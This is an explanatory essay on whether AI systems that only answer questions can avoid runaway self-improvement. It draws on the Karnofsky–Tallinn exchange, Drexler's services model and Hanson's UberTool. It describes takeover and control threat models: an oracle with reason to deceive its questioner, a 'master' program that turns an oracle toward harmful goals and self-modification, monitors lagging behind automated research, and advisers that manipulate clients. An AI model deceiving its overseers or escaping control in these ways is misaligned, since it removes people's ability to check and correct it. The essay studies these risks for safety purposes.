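# Tool AI versus agentic AI: can systems that only answer questions avoid runaway self-improvement?

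## What tools, oracles and agents are, and which feedback is feared

A navigation program such as Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A self-driving car also plans a route, but then drives it. The distinction between tool AI and agentic AI extends this difference to far more capable systems. A tool reports its result to a person, while an agent acts on it. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The route planner is Karnofsky's example. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part of the critique.

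The distinction matters because of the fear of runaway self-improvement. If AI systems become good at AI research, each generation could help produce a better one, and progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to check it. Some researchers think a system that only answers questions people give it would avoid this danger while keeping most of the benefits. Others think good enough answers would be sufficient to drive the same acceleration.

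### Tools, oracles and agents

In Karnofsky's definition, both kinds of program first calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then explains the calculation to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Both can wait for a request, so waiting does not distinguish them. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* gave the example of two systems that stay idle until a user speaks. The user tells the agent "Take me to my house" and asks the tool for the quickest way there. Both systems plan a route, but only the agent drives the car.

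Engineers who build agents from language models use a similar test. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, define an agent as a system that pursues a goal through a loop: it observes the state of things, chooses an action, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A bare model that someone invokes once is not an agent on this definition. Put the same model inside a loop, with memory and some means of acting, and it becomes one. (Confusingly, engineers also use the word "tools" for those means of acting, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A tool in that sense is something an agent uses, not a kind of AI.)

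*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an oracle as an AI that only answers questions and does not act in the world in any other way. From the outside, an oracle looks just like a tool, and the word "solver" can cover both, but people imagine them working differently inside. Karnofsky complained that discussions of oracles usually pictured an agent in a box, a system with a utility function (a numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is) whose makers hope to control it by force. Such a system might have a reason to mislead its questioner. A tool as Karnofsky conceived it has no overall aim, so although it can misread a question or rank the wrong option first, there is no reason to expect it to deceive deliberately.

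The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AI systems into "castes" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). Besides tools there are three:

- an oracle only answers questions;
- a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next;
- a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.

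Grace points out that "sovereign" would also cover an AI that held down an office job and had no designs on the world. The boundaries between Bostrom's castes are also blurry. A genie might describe what it is about to do before doing it, and if it could never proceed without approval, it would be close to a tool with an "execute" button. Bostrom also held that each caste could more or less emulate the others, so the castes differ less in what they could ultimately do than in how people would try to control them.

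Grace proposed two underlying scales: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. The two can vary independently. Grace's example is a program that reads scientific papers and writes good popular science books, unsupervised and without optimising for any particular result, so it is low on both scales. Whether it counts as a tool depends on which scale one uses, and a fair amount of the disagreement about tool AI comes from people using different ones. From here on, "tool" has Karnofsky's sense of a system that reports instead of executing, which leaves open whether something like a goal could still arise inside it.

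### Breadth is not autonomy

How many subjects a system can handle is separate from whether it carries out its own conclusions. Tools and agents both come in specialised and general forms, although people often picture a tool as a modest, specialised program and an agent as a general intelligence.

A pocket calculator or a route planner is a narrow tool. Bostrom counted calculators as narrow oracles that are already superintelligent, which is true of their arithmetic. A self-driving car is a narrow agent because it acts continuously and without asking, but only on roads. Early chatbots were general tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recalls in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that between 2023 and 2025 its staff used chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they then copied into a text editor. Current versions of Claude are general agents because they can run code themselves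 and delegate hours of work to other agents.

A chatbot can become a coding agent without gaining any breadth. Chen and colleagues' loop, for example, turns a model into an agent without teaching it any new subjects. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software functions that agents call, defines autonomy as the ability to fulfil tasks without external direction, and makes the related point that autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on which functions it can access.

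Research definitions do not always keep breadth and autonomy separate. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as its own dimension, running from highly specialised agents to general-purpose ones. Yet their definition of an agent, as quoted in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), includes "goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". Read strictly, "multiple domains" would exclude the self-driving car. They also describe the more general agents as able to set their own objectives, which adds autonomy to the upper end of a scale meant to measure breadth. The separate dimensions are the more useful part of their scheme. Breadth is also a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier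 scheme for offering only the labels "narrow" and "general", and replaced them with five levels.

A rule that forbids AI systems to act on their own does not restrict how broad they are, and an autonomous system that only does AI research would still be allowed under a rule that keeps systems narrow.

### Four kinds of feedback

"Self-improving AI" can refer to several feedback loops, and an argument against one may not rule out the others. The table separates them by what completes the loop and by what happens when a human step is added. In a human step, a person must read, judge and carry out an output before it has any effect.

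| Feedback | What closes the circle | Effect of a human step |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | The system changes its own code or weights and continues in the altered form | Interrupts it, if only a person can install the change |
| Research feedback | AI output makes later AI systems better, and these contribute more in turn | May slow it, but the circle can run through people |
| Outcome feedback | Training uses the consequences of a system's outputs to change the system | Does not interrupt it by itself; people's reactions can supply the training data |
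| An agent's adjustment | The agent observes the result of its action and chooses the next one | Interrupts it, unless the person keeps reporting results back |

Self-modification is the kind of feedback familiar from fiction, and researchers have built modest examples. Chen and colleagues cite two, the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrite their own code. The easiest part for such an agent to rewrite is its scaffold, the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and passes on or carries out its output. A system that only answers questions can also modify itself, so anyone who wants to prevent that has to make it a separate requirement. In a technique called test-time training, for example, a model's weights change in response to the question it has received. Such a system could do nothing in the outside world except answer, and still be slightly different afterwards.

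Research feedback can occur without any system changing its own code. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a more efficient training method, tests the suggestion, finds that it works and uses it to train the next model, which then gives better suggestions. Each model helps to improve the next, even though a person approves every step. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is purely structural, meaning that the process refers back to itself, whoever does the work. They add that weak, non-autonomous forms are arguably already under way, such as automated tuning of training settings.

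*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a mathematical model on this view. The model covers a whole research system, which may include people, laboratories and computing infrastructure as well as AI. Only a fraction of each potential research gain from better AI survives evaluation and integration and reaches the successor system. Burtsev calls this fraction operational closure, which is different from autonomy. It can be high even when many people are involved, if they check and integrate AI contributions efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous workflow whose outputs keep failing their tests. A person in the feedback loop therefore does not automatically break it. The model takes the fraction as an input, so it does not estimate how much human reviewers hold back a real laboratory.

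The third circle, outcome feedback, is the easiest to overlook because it can run through a system that looks like a perfect tool. For example, a company might record how long its route planner's users take to complete their journeys and keep retraining the program to lower the average. Drivers would be free to ignore its suggestions, but the program might still learn to send some of them the long way round to keep a road clear for the rest. It could learn this without anyone asking for it, because the consequences of its advice came back as training data. Training on a fixed record of journeys made before the program existed would avoid this feedback, since the program's advice could not have influenced the record. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a non-agentic predictor aims to cut this circle through a condition called consequence-invariance, which requires that the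 effects of the system's answers play no part in shaping it.

An agent adjusts to the results of its own actions within a single task, and the system itself may not change in any lasting way. For example, whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, but no one intervenes between attempts. With a solver, a person would have to run each version and report the time, which would limit how quickly one attempt could follow another.

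The same work can contribute to more than one feedback loop. If engineers used the faster code from such a test to train Claude's successor, an agent's adjustment would also have contributed to research feedback. These loops are still distinct, so removing the agent would not necessarily remove them all.

Human involvement also comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal, such as a test suite, judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, a fully closed loop, there is no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the second group, though the survey may miss the most advanced work because it covers the leading companies only through what they publish. Advocates of tool AI usually have in mind a person reading and carrying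 out every output, which is stricter than what most of this research assumes.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The fear of runaway improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (as quoted on organism.earth).

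Good's argument requires a machine that can produce designs, but he did not specify whether the machine would build them, replace itself, or leave the rest to engineers. Three years earlier, he had pictured something close to a tool. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), people educate a machine as clever as the young Newton, teach it how it was made, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". Good called such machines "futuristic oracles" and wanted there to be only one eventually, under United Nations control. He also suggested that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, in which case people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also read Good's idea as one about feedback in technological development, which need not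 involve a program rewriting itself.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't determine how much better the new one will be or how long the next improvement will take. Sienicki and Sienicki list shortages of computing power, energy and data, along with diminishing returns, among the things that could keep a real feedback loop from running away. Burtsev expresses the issue as a ratio. Each advance makes further research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. If the first effect outweighs the second, the ratio is above one and small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. They fade if the ratio is below one, and a ratio that starts above one can fall below it if the remaining problems become hard enough. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense therefore requires research feedback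 that is strong enough, for long enough, to keep progress accelerating.

Two questions remain about systems that work only through people. The first is whether this restriction removes these kinds of feedback, and the second is whether such a system can still speed up AI research. The answers are linked, because the more a system contributes to AI research, the harder it is to argue that the restriction has removed research feedback.

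## Karnofsky's case that powerful AI can remain a tool

Karnofsky worked out the idea of a tool AI while deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that donors kept asking about. Its staff expected people eventually to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. They thought an AGI would pursue some built-in goal with overwhelming power, so they wanted to work out beforehand which goals would be safe, a project they called "Friendliness" theory. In May and June 2011 Karnofsky argued about this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a major donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange, which opens with an edited transcript of a phone call on May 10 and continues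 by email. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call.

The public version came a year later, when Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute built an AGI with a "Friendly" goal, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it. The goal, the programmers' formalisation of it, or the machine's model of the world might be wrong, and nobody could have found the mistake by experiment first. A machine that only reported its conclusions would allow such experiments. People could also ask it for help with Friendliness theory, or use it to examine a goal before any agent pursued it, so he saw the tool partly as a step towards a safe agent.

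### The "Google Maps AGI"

As Karnofsky defined them, a tool and an agent differ only in the last step, where the tool reports the best-scoring action and the agent executes it. The tool also reports the action's likely intermediate effects and which other actions scored well. Neither the calculation nor the report contains an instruction to raise the score in the real world.

In an email to Tallinn he had already written this out as pseudocode, a sketch of a program that leaves out the details. He called the system a "Google Maps AGI". Line by line, it works like this:

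1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky wanted it to understand what the speaker wants about as well as a human listener would.
2. A loop goes through a fixed list of all possible actions, one at a time.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` estimates what would happen if someone took it. It uses a fixed set of data, larger than any person could process.
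4. The scoring rule gives the predicted outcome a number.
5. If the number is higher than any before it, the program stores that action as the new leader.
6. At the end of the list, `report` displays the leading action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

A user who disliked the answer could add a constraint and run the program again. Karnofsky said that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that people and computers could not already do. He asked Tallinn which function was the worrying one, and Tallinn also named `prediction_function`. Tallinn later complained that by defining the whole system as an AGI, they had turned the predictor into "a rug" with all the potential problems underneath it.

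Karnofsky thought the predictor could become this good without improving itself. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic almost as soon as engineers knew how to make them do it, without rewriting their own code. If researchers understood how the human brain turns data into predictions, they could run the same method on better hardware with more data. AGI might then arrive very suddenly and still be a tool.

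The sketch leaves out how the system would choose which actions to score. No program could score every possible action, so something would have to decide which ones to consider, and much of the system's intelligence would go into that choice. Karnofsky also assumed that programmers would be able to separate the scoring from the execution. He found it intuitive that intelligence works in separable steps, though he was "not highly confident", and he allowed that some routes to AGI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might have no tool mode. His main evidence was the software of the time. IBM's Watson, for instance, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its top candidate answers with a score for each. That is reasonable evidence about programs that people write step by step, but weaker evidence about systems that learn their own internal steps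 from data.

Some critics objected that a good predictor would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool works with the data it is given and can recommend what else to collect and why, if more would help. But he also expected developers to drop some of the human reviews of data collection after seeing the process work as intended, so even a tool could gain a little autonomy over time.

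### Tallinn's three scenarios and the "master" program

On the phone, Tallinn first worried that a powerful system might take over the planet's matter for computing hardware just to find or check an answer. He later proposed testing any supposedly safe oracle by asking it a really hard mathematical question and explaining what guarantees that its attempt to answer has no harmful side effects. He also suspected that an oracle would have implicit goals, such as making its answers as likely as possible to be true. Karnofsky did not see how making predictions would lead a system to interfere with the world. He thought a computer could consider the consequences of actions without performing them, as people do.

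The emails then turned to self-improvement. Tallinn saw three possibilities for what he called a limited oracle:

- It cannot predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it is not really more powerful than its creators, and there is no sudden takeoff.
- It can predict those effects better than its developers can, and it makes the changes to become still more powerful. This is the classic runaway.
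- It could find improvements but does not make them.

At first Tallinn assumed that an oracle of the last kind would need special protective mechanisms. Karnofsky asked why, and offered a two-line program that calculates a prediction and then prints it. Tallinn accepted that the oracle might have no drive to improve itself, but he still thought the arrangement unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program. The master would have a measurable goal, repeatedly query the oracle about what to do next, and carry out the answers. In Tallinn's example, it keeps asking which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. If the master requested better code for the oracle and installed it, the result would again be runaway self-improvement.

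Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn asked whether the extension would be trivial, Karnofsky wrote "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. This is a large concession, because if the extension is easy, the tool's safety depends on nobody wanting to make it.

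It has turned out to be easy. Tallinn's master program is roughly what engineers now call a scaffold, and the loop in Chen and colleagues' definition of an agent serves the same purpose. Tallinn also foresaw that rival owners would want to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person.

### Three answers on self-improvement

Karnofsky knew that many people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code and expected the result to be an agent. He disagreed with both claims and gave three separate answers.

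One of Karnofsky's arguments was that self-improvement can stop. Developers could put a tool through a powerful process of improvement that ends after a set number of rounds or at some threshold of intelligence, and the result would be another tool. He had told Tallinn in 2011 that even a greedy owner might proceed this way. The owner would modify the predictor, ask it for a way to take over the world, stop if the plan looked fast and reliable enough, and otherwise modify it again. Such an owner would strongly want to avoid letting the system change itself beyond recognition and act on its own.

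This answers the claim that a self-improving AI must be an agent, but it does little to limit how powerful the system becomes. If each round doubled some measure of ability, ten rounds would multiply it about a thousandfold, and the owner could then start another ten. A threshold is only useful if the test for it still works on a system more capable than the people who wrote the test. Karnofsky also wrote that he would not trust any proof that a heavily self-modified AGI was still Friendly, however carefully people had checked it. It is hard to see why he should have been more confident that a heavily modified tool was still a tool.

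Karnofsky also argued that self-improvement was likely to arrive late in AI's development. Trial and error can produce a superhuman chess program because the programmer knows the rules and can simulate the game. Nobody has a perfect simulation of the world in which a program could learn general intelligence. A program that rewrote itself would therefore need another way to tell which changes were improvements, and Karnofsky thought this required a formal understanding of intelligence. Anyone who had that could build the Google Maps AGI directly. Evolution had refined human prediction through millions of years of trial and error that no machine could repeat. So an AGI might well design "all-powerful weapons" and cure every disease before it could find a change that it knew would improve its predictions in every domain. Karnofsky restated the argument in his 2012 essay, writing that the relevant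 kind of self-improvement would probably come with or after strong AGI.

Tallinn thought Karnofsky gave evolution too much credit. He argued that human cognition is a recent invention and probably far from the best possible, since evolution had to build it out of unsuitable materials and selected it for the survival of genes rather than for thinking well. A nonhuman mind would probably find easy improvements. An intelligence explosion also might not require a system to improve itself, if it could program a different one. Karnofsky concluded that there was a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own algorithm and a substantial probability that it could not, at least not efficiently.

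Karnofsky's third answer was that owners would have better uses for the system than having it improve itself. Someone who had just switched on a Google Maps AGI would want medical advances or superweapons as soon as possible, and would first check whether the existing system could deliver them. Karnofsky said that, as the owner, he might be afraid to let the system reprogram itself. He would also expect at least a week's lead over everyone else, which he thought was long enough to build an insurmountable advantage without taking that risk.

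It seemed to Tallinn that the easiest gain for a developer who was not worried about safety would be to use the system to improve its own code. Programmers already use compilers (programs that translate code into a form a machine can run) to compile new versions of the same compilers. Software teams are also always short of programming talent, so they would have little reason not to use a system that could program well.

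In his reply, Karnofsky accepted that people would use tool AI in AI research. He wrote that he would bet on developers using a budding AGI in any way that was clearly safe. They might ask it how it could be improved and consider its suggestions, or build specialised programs that ran improvement loops on particular parts of the work. He thought they were unlikely to give it open-ended authority to intervene in the world. But if a person asks an AI how to build a better AI and then builds it, that is still research feedback, with a human carrying out one of the steps.

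### Narrow, or an oracle in disguise

After two weeks of emails, Tallinn told Karnofsky he suspected that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow AI or an "oracle in disguise". A narrow AI would be safe only because it was far below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle would seem safe only because he and Karnofsky were imagining it working in a narrow domain.

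Tallinn said that a system that could invent superweapons but not improve its own algorithm sounded narrow. He added that a narrow system would leave its owners open to attack in whatever areas it did not understand. Karnofsky disagreed. He said that programming was not the main difficulty in self-improvement, and that it might be impossible for any intelligence to improve on evolution's algorithm without enormous amounts of experiment. He also said that failing to predict individual people did not show that a system was narrow, since humans cannot predict exactly what an insect will do either. Even if he was wrong on both counts, he argued, people could still build a tool able to reprogram itself and choose not to have it do so.

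Tallinn then stopped objecting that the system was narrow and agreed to assume a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. A general system that only reports is conceivable, and Karnofsky had said all along that he thought of his system as a kind of oracle. But the assumption helps him less than it seems to, because once a tool is that capable, its safety can no longer depend on there being things it can't work out. It has to come from limits on what the tool does and from how people use it.

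Early in the exchange, Karnofsky called the system "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about someone connecting it to a runaway program. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to let other people impose checks and balances. But he thought the first reckless and unethical person to turn one on "probably wins, with or without self-modification". His account implies that a world without self-improving AI could still end in catastrophe. The 2012 essay claims only that tools, though dangerous, are much safer than agents.

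By the end of June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had found a disagreement they could quantify. As Tallinn understood it, Karnofsky was more than 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability below 10% simply because all of these conditions had to hold, and probably below 1% after considering the other evidence. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position, though it might be close enough for their purposes. He thought the most likely outcome was that people working with narrow AI would make the institute's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI. Tools accounted for most of the remaining scenarios, which did involve AGI, but he considered those a fairly small part of the possibilities. He also objected to multiplying the probabilities of the conditions,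 since any prediction can be restated as a long list of them, and he thought the institute's scenario was the one that required too many.

Karnofsky complained in the 2012 essay that the institute had published practically nothing on why an AGI could not be a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

### Programming came first

Recent figures on AI-written code bear on Karnofsky's claim about the order of abilities. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes'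 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had written no code by hand for more than two months.

By then, AI had not cured every disease, produced all-powerful weapons or given any owner control of the world. The companies had put their systems to work on AI development rather than saving them for more tempting uses. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by September Anthropic was saying Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Tallinn's guess about software teams and programming talent was the better one.

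The share of code written by AI is a crude measure, though. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up for engineers. Most of the rise at Anthropic came after Claude could run code itself, so the figure reflects the use of agents more than tools.

A better defence of Karnofsky than either of these points is that his claim was about a system that could improve its own general intelligence without human help or lengthy real-world experiments. He never said programming would come late. The strict version of his claim has held so far. In mid-2026 Anthropic still reported large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and said that AI could not yet design and develop its successor by itself.

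The all-round superhuman predictor that Karnofsky had in mind matters less than he thought, because people can improve AI without one. He asked how a program could evaluate changes to itself if nobody had formalised intelligence. Developers can now evaluate a change well enough by training a small model with it and measuring whether the model predicts text better or passes more tests. This trial and error doesn't require simulating the whole world. (His chess example is also dated. He granted that a program could in theory teach itself from the rules alone, but said that superhuman chess programs had mostly come from people writing the right algorithm. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing itself, starting with only the rules.) According to Anthropic, most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A system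 that programs well can do a good deal of that work while it is still mediocre at much else, so AI can start helping to improve AI long before anyone builds such a predictor.

### Karnofsky's later view

By 2016 Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell, and had changed his mind about the risks of AI. He summarises the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the details.

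In 2012, few people with relevant credentials shared the institute's fears. Karnofsky guessed that the rest had a good reason they had not bothered to write down, and his best candidate was the difference between tools and agents. He then moved to San Francisco, met more people who worked on AI, and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researcher answer it with an argument like his, which made him doubt that the distinction was important.

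Karnofsky also had technical reasons. He now thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, in which a large network learns its own internal calculations from data, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answer. The report at the end of his pseudocode was supposed to show this. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

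Karnofsky wrote that new observations had changed his mind, though he was still not certain that he had been right to change it. He did not believe he had been stubborn or had missed a simple logical error. In 2016 he still saw some potential in the tool approach, but also a greater risk that nobody would be able to make it work. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

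## Drexler's case that AI research can speed itself up without agents

Karnofsky expected developers to ask a tool for help with AI research, but he treated this as a side issue. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, saw it as the main route to superintelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that AI systems could make AI research faster and faster without anyone building an agent that improves itself. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services.

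### A collection of services

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. It has a definite result and uses limited time and resources. Translation is his standard example. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but its job is still only to turn one text into another.

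"Comprehensive" means that the services together cover whatever people want done, including building new services. If nobody has a system that designs bridges, a development service produces one. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, Drexler explained that the word takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He avoided the older term because people who use it usually mean an agent. In his model, the whole collection of services has the general ability, and no single system needs to have all of it.

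Some of the services Drexler describes are agents. A self-driving car provides a service, and he expected people to want many agents of this kind, built for one job and stable once released. He saw no need for an "AGI agent", a single general system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. His argument therefore gives only limited support to advocates of tool AI. A program that trains a hundred networks overnight, keeps the best and tries variations on it is a narrow agent by Chen and colleagues' definition, but to Drexler it is another service. When he writes that AI research can do without agents, he still allows for programs that carry out steps without a person.

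### How one improvement travels

AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing training algorithms, searching for architectures (the layout of a network's layers and connections), building benchmarks and designing chips. These tasks are loosely connected, and none requires competence at everything. Drexler argues that if advances in AI can automate all human tasks bit by bit, they can also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, because those are human tasks.

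The deduction doesn't include dates, and anyone who doubts that AI will ever do all human tasks can reject its premise. But Drexler could cite work from 2017 in which programs searched for better training settings, network designs and learning algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and he expected that job and fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

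An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Training adjusts the numerical weights in a network a little at a time, and an update rule determines the size and direction of each adjustment. A better rule would travel through Drexler's arrangement roughly like this:

1. A search system proposes thousands of update rules, within limits that researchers have set.
2. A testing system trains small networks with each rule and measures how well they perform on a benchmark.
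3. The best rule goes into a library of components.
4. A building system takes the rule from the library and uses it to train a new search system, along with a new chip designer and a new translator. Each gets more out of the same amount of computing than its predecessor did.
5. The testing system compares the new search system with the old one, and developers release the new one if it does better.
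6. The new search system begins the next round and finds rules that the old one would have missed.

By the last step the research feedback loop is complete, although no system has changed its own code or weights. The old search system is unchanged, and its developers could switch it back on. Drexler makes the same point about the "AI builder" system, since it is itself a product of AI research.

Drexler also had a practical reason for preferring fixed versions to systems that modify themselves. Self-driving cars don't learn individually. A thousand cars that pool their experience gather it a thousand times faster than one car would, and the manufacturer can use it to train one new version, test it and send it to every car. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. This is a good argument against self-modification, but the pooled experience includes the effects of the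 systems already in use and people's reactions to them. Drexler's model therefore keeps the feedback loop from outcomes to training that Bengio's proposal is meant to remove.

### An intelligence explosion without an agent

Drexler agreed with advocates of tool AI that people can have the benefits of powerful AI without agents, but he did not think avoiding agents would prevent runaway self-improvement. He called the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and thought its mechanisms were already at work. He thought people had become complacent because they believed an explosion required a self-improving agent.

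Drexler argued, in part, that a self-improving agent would be harder to build. To improve itself without help, it would have to do everything an AI laboratory does, from inventing algorithms to testing the results. Combining all that work in one agent doesn't make any of it simpler, and it adds the job of integrating it into a single system. He could not see what anyone would gain by this.

Drexler also pointed out that in the usual story of an AI takeover, a system becomes good at improving algorithms before it learns enough about the world to seize control of it. At that earlier stage, developers could use the system for ordinary research tasks and inspect and test what it produced. Drexler expected them to use it to improve AI one component at a time, whereas Karnofsky thought the owner of a very powerful system would find other uses for it more tempting.

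This is enough to show that research feedback doesn't need a self-improving agent. Drexler offers much less on whether the feedback would be strong enough for an explosion. He wrote that the pace of development would have "no obvious limits", but he did not estimate how much each round of improvements would add to the next, which determines whether Burtsev's ratio stays above one.

### Guidance from outside the research process

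Drexler thought this acceleration would be "readily controlled", and that competition for speed need not push people out of the roles that matter for safety. His argument depends on separating three kinds of human involvement:

- **Participation** means doing some of the work inside the research process, which may then have to wait for a person.
- **Guidance** means setting the objectives and judging the results, for instance by checking whether new components are useful in real products.
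- **Monitoring** means watching where information flows, how much computing each part uses and what the finished components can do, so that people can intervene.

Researchers delay each round only if they have to participate in it. In the update rule example, they could decide in advance how to weigh accuracy against the computation required, then inspect the library once a month while the search ran through thousands of rounds.

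Drexler also distinguished basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms, training methods and components, which need not directly affect anything outside the laboratory. Applications drive cars or treat patients, so developing them takes a lot of human attention. He did not see this as a drawback, because finding out what people want is part of making a useful product. Basic research could therefore run very fast while applications remained under close supervision.

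In the human step that Karnofsky had in mind, people participate in the process. Drexler's plan removes that participation from the fastest part. The resulting process resembles the arrangement in Chen and colleagues' survey in which automatic tests judge each change and people audit the outcomes.

This kind of monitoring avoids delaying research only as long as the monitors find nothing worth stopping for. If a review takes a week and a round of research takes a day, seven more rounds will have built on a suspicious component before anyone has judged it. Pausing the research would prevent this, but it would make the monitors participants in the research process. Drexler left open what they should look for, expecting experience and safety research to settle it. Keeping research apart from applications also doesn't protect people for long. A better training method does no harm while it sits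 in a library, but anyone with access to the library can use it to train a more dangerous application.

### The dangers Drexler accepted

Drexler thought a world of AI services could still be dangerous, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. If services can build any AI system on request, they can build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals. Comprehensive services would make such agents easier to build, and he thought someone probably would build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to see AGI achieved. He worried, for example, about an agent that simply tried to make as much money as possible. Services might also interact in ways that make them behave like an agent, without anyone planning it.

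Drexler also expected some harm from services that worked as intended. Criminals could use them, and companies could make products that are addictive or that please people while misleading them. As a partial remedy for AI advisers, he proposed that developers score advice by how well things would go *if* the client followed it, so that the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client into agreeing. But if advisers compete, users may still choose the ones whose advice appeals to them most.

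Drexler's main hope for containing dangerous agents was that people would already have superhuman services for security, testing and surveillance when the first one appeared. This requires the defences to exist before the agents do. But by his own account, the same development services could produce both, and someone in a hurry to build an agent would have no reason to wait for the defenders.

### Hanson's UberTool

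Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already asked in 2008 whether a set of tools could improve one another so quickly that their owner could take over the world. His posts opened a long online debate with Yudkowsky, which was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle. For example, faster computers help engineers design better chips, which go into faster computers. When a circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve rapidly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Storms usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

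Hanson then imagined a firm called UberTool, which has found a promising set of such tools and asks a venture capitalist for money. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to expand suddenly and "basically 'take over the world.'" Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

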